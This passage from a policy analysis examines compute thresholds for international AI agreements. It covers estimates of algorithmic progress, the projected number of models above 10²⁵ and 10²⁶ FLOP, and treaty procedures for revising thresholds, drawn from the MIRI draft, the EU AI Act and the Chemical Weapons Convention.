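The MIRI author expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an interval from 2 to 50, though its author admits that this guess might change from one day to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2 to 6.

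### Why the estimates differ so widely

Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, which the MIRI estimate includes. MIRI also measured how little compute developers need to match a level that another developer has already reached. This takes less compute than reaching the level first, because a newcomer can train on an existing model's answers. Epoch gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with only 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate of 6 excludes such models.

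The data are also thin. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so a trend line may rest on only a few models, and Epoch found one that implied a 30,000-fold improvement each year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. If the more efficient developer's model comes later, the difference looks like progress over time. Epoch's author reports that a similar criticism could mean one of their own estimates is up to nine times too high.

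Developers can also train a model to do well on known benchmarks without making it equally useful elsewhere. One reader who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the results were reasonable, if slightly high, as a measure of the cost of achieving a benchmark score, but too high as a measure of algorithmic progress.

Finally, some improvements raise efficiency more in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. By Epoch's account, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the trend is extrapolated to larger runs, this change accounts for most of the progress the paper measures, and efficiency at 10²³ FLOP improves only 2.23-fold a year. But the experiments stopped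 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this figure depends on extrapolating to runs 100,000 times larger.

If efficiency gains depend on scale, a treaty that bans large runs would slow the rate at which its threshold goes out of date. The ban would also deprive small models of better teacher models, although developers could still use those already published. Nobody has tested either effect. An agreement that only requires declarations would get neither benefit, and its drafters should probably look at the catch-up rates, since these describe the least compute needed for a given capability. Even at 2-fold a year, the bottom of Epoch's interval, a fixed threshold allows ten times as much effective compute after 3.3 years.

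### Ability that comes from elsewhere

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, while models that do not reason at length have gained only 6. Falling prices encourage developers to let models reason for longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold each year because of better hardware, better algorithms and market forces, so a user can pay for many more attempts at a problem with the same money.

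Suppose a developer always uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a model. At first, 90 percent of this, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, goes to pre-training. Later, 40 percent goes to pre-training, 30 percent to reinforcement learning and 30 percent to inference. Under a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that counted only pre-training, the developer would no longer have to declare the model, because pre-training would use only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If reinforcement learning counted as well, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer would still have to declare the model. If the developer then moved another 25 percent of the total from training to inference, the counted compute would fall to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

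The shift also makes it harder for treaty partners to check declared totals from outside. For an ordinary language model, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It did not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer.

Lowering the threshold would catch some of the models that learn from larger ones, but it would also catch many others. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP had a student that needed the same fraction of its teacher's training compute as DistilBERT did, the student would need 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, and most were probably of no concern to anyone outside the companies that made them. Asking developers to name a model's teacher, as suggested earlier, would be more useful than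 lowering the threshold.

### Two thresholds from 2025 to 2030

The table tracks two limits from the MIRI draft: 16 H100-equivalents for a cluster and 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run. The slow case uses the lower end of Epoch's interval for chips and the 3-fold rate for training methods. The fast case uses the upper end for chips and Epoch's best guess of 10-fold for methods.

| In 2030 | Slow case | Fast case |
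|---|---|---|
| Price of 16 H100-equivalents ($500,000 in 2025) | $107,000 | $40,000 |
| Cluster that $500,000 buys | 74 H100-equivalents | 202 H100-equivalents |
| Compute needed in 2025 to match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Run limit that keeps capability at its 2025 level | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP |

If the agreement is meant to exempt anyone who spends less than $500,000, the cluster threshold has to rise to 74 or 202 H100-equivalents. At the speed the draft assumes, a cluster of 16 needs two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a cluster of 74 could do it in about five months and one of 202 in two months. Raising the cluster threshold to keep up with prices would therefore make it much less useful for enforcing the run limit.

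Holding capability constant leads to the opposite problem. 16 H100s could reach the new run limit in three days in the slow case, and a single H100 could do so in under three hours in the fast case. To keep such a run as slow as it was in 2025, the cluster threshold would have to fall below one H100, which is too small for any inspectorate to look for. It would have to fall that far within two and a half years in the slow case and about 14 months in the fast one.

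The 10²⁹ FLOP in the fast case is only an extrapolation. Nobody is known to have trained a model at close to that scale, and the efficiency gains might not continue that far. In the slow case, a training run at the draft's limit in 2030 would be equivalent to about half the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch estimates xAI used to train Grok-3, released in February 2025.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason, so neither case describes their agreement working as planned. They also expect their limit to be somewhat out of date by the time the agreement takes effect. Models trained at the limit will be more capable then than they are today, they write, "potentially much more".

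### How many models will exceed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP?

Besides the models it had identified above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, Epoch could not confidently rule out 22 others. The forecast mentioned earlier is for roughly 100 to 300 models above this threshold by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The projection extends past trends in spending on the largest cluster, the number of models released each year, and how compute is divided among them. The projected total for 2030 falls to 61 if investment stalls after the clusters already under construction, and rises to 528 if the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by then and many companies train at a similar scale.

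These figures cover only models notable enough for Epoch's database, and they count all later versions of a model as one. The database misses more models as a threshold falls behind the frontier. Only 156 of 324 known models above 10²³ FLOP qualified as notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. By 2030, 10²⁶ FLOP may be equally far behind the frontier, so an inspectorate could receive several times as many declarations as the forecast suggests. However, the forecast did not account for a shift from training to inference, which would leave fewer models above the threshold.

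### Are fixed thresholds already obsolete?

Ansari points out that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months, while the EU's threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP and the law has no formula to adjust it. On this view, the threshold is already failing because it covers more and more models that are far from the frontier and misses smaller ones that can do what only the largest could do a few years ago.

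The reply builds on LawAI's description of a threshold as a filter. A filter only has to pick out the few developers likely to build something new, not every dangerous model, and those developers still use far more compute than anyone else.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave this reply a theoretical basis in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They describe two effects of better chips and methods: more people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and each developer can achieve more with its budget (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown wanted governments to watch these developers closely and use the warning to prepare defences before the same capabilities became widely available.

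Later evidence supports both effects. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied. At the frontier, however, most progress came from training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while industry-wide improvements made its use only 7.5 times more efficient. But a lead can be short. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months, as Epoch notes, and with less training compute.

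How much warning a fixed threshold gives depends on the disputed rates of improvement. Suppose developers must declare any run that uses 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and the largest developer reaches a dangerous capability with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, other developers could reach it without declaring a run after 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of 16, they could do so after ten months. That may be enough warning for an agreement meant to tell governments what is coming, but it is not enough for an agreement meant to stop anyone from having the capability, because then the second developer to reach it matters as much as the first.

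### A share of the largest run

A relative threshold changes with the compute used in the largest known run. For example, a state might have to declare every run that uses more than a tenth of that amount. If the largest known run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of writing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a factor of roughly 3,000 if the current trend continues. A thousandfold increase would raise this threshold to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

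The main advantage of setting the threshold relative to the year's largest training run is a steady workload. In Epoch's median scenario, 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run, while a total of 235 will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then. A relative threshold would also exclude small developers, whom the rule was never meant to cover.

But a relative threshold ranks developers by compute and doesn't measure how dangerous their models are. It rises fastest when the largest companies spend most, so a model that had to be declared one year may be exempt the next, even though it is no less dangerous. It also misses developers with more efficient methods. A company that needs only a sixtieth of the largest developer's compute to get the same result would be well below a threshold of one-tenth.

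The calculation fails when the largest run is secret. Suppose a state has hidden a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest run that others know about is 5 × 10²⁶. The others will apply a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ instead of the correct 5 × 10²⁶, and will declare runs that the agreement was meant to exempt. The state hiding the run can work out the correct threshold but cannot use it openly without revealing the run. If the rule refers to the actual largest run, whether or not it is known, that state can truthfully omit a run of 4 × 10²⁶ from its declaration, and its partners will think it has cheated.

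Falsely claiming a huge run does more harm than hiding one. If a company announced a run of 10²⁸ FLOP that never took place, the threshold would jump to 10²⁷ FLOP and nearly every real run would become exempt. Even honest estimates could shift the threshold considerably. If outsiders misjudge the largest run by Epoch's average factor of 2.2, a threshold that should be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could fall anywhere from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

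Hardware is a safer reference point because large sites are hard to hide. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch, so a cluster threshold set at 1 percent of the largest site would be 15,000. The threshold would still jump when a much larger site opened. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would raise the threshold to 37,000, and owners of clusters between the old and new thresholds would no longer have to declare them.

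The agreement could raise its threshold for training runs only on the basis of verified runs. A company that wanted its smaller runs exempted would then have to show inspectors its largest one.

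## Who may change a threshold, and how?

If the compute threshold in a ban stays fixed, the ban weakens as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, two years of deadlock weaken the ban as much as raising the threshold ninefold would. A procedure that makes the threshold hard to change therefore helps any state that prefers a weaker ban. But if the threshold is too easy to change, a state could rewrite a rule it was about to break.

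### The thirty-day rule in the MIRI draft

In the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body proposes new thresholds, based partly on tests of models trained within the limits. The United States and China can each veto the body's decisions through the Executive Council. If delay would pose a security risk, the body's director can change the training limits or the cluster threshold immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, which requires the consent of both governments.

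Suppose tests show that a model trained with 4 × 10²³ FLOP can help someone design a pathogen. The director could lower the ban to 10²³ FLOP the same day. If either government refused to approve the change, the old limit would return a month later, and a developer with 1,000 H100s could then complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

Scher and colleagues value consensus because it protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. They also worry that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions if nobody could stop them. But the veto also blocks the stricter limits that a ban needs when it weakens over time.

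Under the draft, the director could use the emergency power to raise a threshold as well as lower it. If the director raised the ban threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for thirty days, a developer with about 3,900 H100s could complete a run of that size before the change lapsed, and would keep the model. It is also unclear whether a veto ends an emergency change immediately, or whether the director may issue the same change again on day 31. Drafters could limit the power to lowering thresholds and let each change last 90 days, with one renewal.

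The technical body could also pause training, including a whole "class of training runs" if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. Pausing every run above 10²³ FLOP would work like lowering the ban's threshold to that level, but without the thirty-day limit. However, either council member could presumably veto such a pause.

Countries outside the council have no vote on threshold changes. They can recommend amendments, which the council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. To leave the agreement, they must give 12 months' notice and either give up their covered clusters or disable them permanently. The council can admit more members, but each new member would also have a veto.

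### How chemicals joined the schedules after Salisbury

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out two procedures for changing the treaty. Under the one for the main text, a majority of all members must vote for an amendment at a special conference, no member may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

Changes to the lists of chemicals follow a simpler procedure:

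1. The OPCW's Director-General circulates the proposal and evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the council recommends approval, members have 90 days to object, and silence counts as consent.
4. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the council or the members choose another period.

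A change takes about a year if no state objects. A single state can delay a change but not block it, because an objection sends the decision to the Conference of the States Parties (the meeting of all members), which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

Members first used this procedure to add chemicals after attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on any schedule. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018, according to the Conference of the States Parties' *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*. The Executive Council recommended it on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed. Russia, which had submitted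 its own list, objected. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both the joint proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal.

At the threefold annual rate, the computing needed for a given AI capability would fall to about a sixth in 600 days. A compute agreement would therefore need shorter deadlines, but it could adopt the rule that silence counts as consent. The MIRI draft is ambiguous about whether that rule applies, because one article lets the technical body "propose" changes while another lets it make changes itself, subject to a veto.

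Two-thirds voting is harder to borrow. It works in a conference of more than 190 states, but in a council of two, any majority requires both votes. If the United States and China lead an agreement, each will probably have a veto in practice, whatever the voting rules, because either could leave.

Drafters would also have to decide which thresholds qualify for the quick route. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every change to the lists of chemicals qualifies, but the tonnages that trigger declarations are in another annex, where only "administrative or technical" changes do. A state that opposed lowering a tonnage could therefore argue that the change was political and did not qualify. A compute treaty could avoid this argument by stating that its thresholds are open to quick revision.

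### The European Commission's unused power

The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts without a new law. The Act's text, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX (2024), requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend this period by another three. No single country can block the change, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object.

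As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one. In September, the published text of the EU AI Act still set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The delay is more likely to come from the phrase "when necessary", which sets no deadline, than from slow procedures. The EU has changed other parts of the AI Act quickly through ordinary legislation. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, the Commission proposed those amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council had both adopted them by 29 June 2026. They took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal. The amended Act does set a deadline for a different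 set of delegated acts, which the Commission must adopt by 2 August 2027. A treaty could likewise require its technical body, every six months, to propose a new value or publish its reasons for keeping the old one.

| Procedure | Speed | Protection against one-sided change | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, emergency change | Immediate, for 30 days | Weak for 30 days | The United States or China can stop it from lasting |
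| MIRI draft, ordinary change | No deadline | Strong for the United States and China, absent for others | Only the United States or China |
| Chemical convention, amendment | Probably years | Very strong | Yes, any member |
| Chemical convention, simplified procedure | About a year, or 600 days in the Novichok case | Fairly strong | No, but it can force a vote |
| EU delegated act | Three to six months after adoption | Fairly strong | No |

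Consensus does not always prevent change. The Wassenaar members raised their computer limit repeatedly by consensus, but they were relaxing a control that their own exporters disliked. Lowering a compute threshold would impose new burdens on the governments that had to approve it.

### Changes that need no new decision

Negotiators can avoid some later vetoes by agreeing in advance how a threshold will change. The simplest way is to write its future values into the treaty. If a ban started at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2027 and the threshold fell threefold each year, it would reach 3.3 × 10²³ in 2028, 1.1 × 10²³ in 2029 and about 1.2 × 10²² in 2031. A state that wanted to stop the decline would then need the consent of every other party, so deadlock would no longer weaken the ban.

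But the schedule could be much too loose or too strict. If the computing needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, the 2031 limit would be more than 120 times too high to keep capability at its 2027 level. If it only halved each year, the limit would be about five times stricter than necessary. The other rules would also have to change, because 16 undeclared H100s could exceed the 2031 limit in nine days.

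The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members adjust the cuts for chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote, which binds every member without ratification. The original text required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 for industrialised countries. Faster cuts were easier to accept because substitutes for CFCs were becoming available, but there may be no comparable substitute for the AI training that a lower limit would rule out.

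**Indexing** replaces the guess with a published measure. The treaty could divide 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimated improvement in algorithms since it took effect. But published estimates vary so widely that the choice of estimate could matter more than the formula. After two years, an improvement of 3-fold a year gives a limit of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, while MIRI's median of 16-fold a year gives 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Governments would have a strong reason to pressure whoever calculated the index. The treaty could use the median of several named estimates and cap the yearly change, for example at a factor of five. If the ban succeeded, publishers would also have no new frontier models to measure, and the technical body's own tests would become the main source of data.

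Businesses may prefer a fixed date to a rule that depends on outside events. The Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators nevertheless chose fixed dates instead of tying the rules' start to the standards' publication.

An expiry date forces governments to review a threshold, but its effect depends on what replaces the threshold when it expires. If the 10²⁴ FLOP limit expired after two years with no replacement, any state that wanted to train larger models could refuse to renew it. If the limit fell to 10²³ FLOP instead, the same state would have a reason to negotiate. MIRI's thirty-day rule restores the earlier value, which favours the government that opposed the change.

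A qualitative test can also supplement a fixed threshold. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the Commission can designate a model below its threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it. An alert from a panel of scientists can prompt the Commission to apply this test. With a declaration threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors could use such a test to require a report on an unusually capable model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

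The test suits declarations better than bans, because nobody can apply it until the model exists. Someone must also judge each model, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other decide which of its companies' models are dangerous. Both might more readily accept an independent panel if its decisions determined only which models must be declared.

A written schedule with an emergency power to tighten it seems the best of these options for an agreement that bans large runs, because it still works if the two leading governments stop cooperating on revisions. A disclosure agreement can tolerate more error, so it could keep a fixed threshold for two or three years and rely on the qualitative test to catch the models the threshold misses.

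### Activities that were lawful the day before

When a threshold is lowered, hardware and models that were previously exempt must be declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar change in June 2020, when Novichok agents were added to Schedule 1. Before then, a laboratory that made one for research on protective equipment did not have to include it in its Schedule 1 declaration. A 180-day delay before the change took effect gave such laboratories time to prepare.

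The MIRI draft's 120-day period for declaring clusters runs from the agreement's start, and the draft sets no period for clusters that are covered only after a later change. If the director used the emergency power to lower the cluster threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, a university with 12 H100 chips would immediately have an undeclared cluster. If the change lapsed a month later, the university might have moved its chips unnecessarily. An emergency change to the cluster threshold should therefore require only that the newly covered clusters be declared, not moved, until the council approves the change.

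Training runs already under way when a threshold falls need a separate rule. Suppose a run with a planned total of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is half finished when the threshold for the ban falls to 10²³ FLOP. The draft requires a state to halt any run it finds above the threshold, and only the technical body can allow the run to resume. Halting may be right if the limit was lowered in response to a new danger, but for scheduled reductions the rule could allow runs that began lawfully to finish.

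Older models are harder to treat fairly. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, companies whose general-purpose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The rules for high-risk systems are more lenient, since they cover older systems only if their design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. A similar exemption in a compute treaty would favor whoever trained first. If the parties lowered the ban threshold to 10²³ FLOP but left the limit for further training unchanged, the owner of a model already trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP could add as much training as a newcomer could use in total.

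After a threshold is lowered, states could have 90 days to declare, once and without penalty, all past runs between the old and new thresholds. This would work only if developers still had their records. An agreement with a declaration threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore require developers from the start to keep basic records of runs above 10²² FLOP, so that states would have the information they needed if the threshold were later lowered.

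### A change that protects its sponsor

A state may also propose a change because of a run it has already done. Suppose a government has hidden a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and proposes raising the ban threshold to 5 × 10²⁴, citing the needs of its companies. If the new threshold also applied to past runs, the hidden run would no longer be a violation. Another government might finish a lawful run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then propose lowering the ban threshold to 10²³ so that no rival could match its model. Either government might have good technical arguments, so its partners could not easily reject the proposal by questioning its motives.

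A state could also seek an exemption for one project instead of a new threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can exempt activities that its director considers safe, including runs above the ban threshold. Either council member can veto an exemption, but two governments that each want one could agree not to veto each other's. Publishing every exemption, with its compute limit and end date, would make such a trade easier for other members to see.

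The treaty could judge each run by the threshold in force when it began, so that a later increase would not excuse a violation. It could also base any exemption for existing models on a date before the proposal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used a similar cutoff when it defined nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date was 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no country could gain the status by testing a bomb during the final negotiations.

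Finally, the agreement could require any state that proposes a new threshold to declare all its runs and clusters between the old and new values before the other states decide. A government hiding a run in that range would then have to reveal it, file a false declaration or withdraw the proposal.
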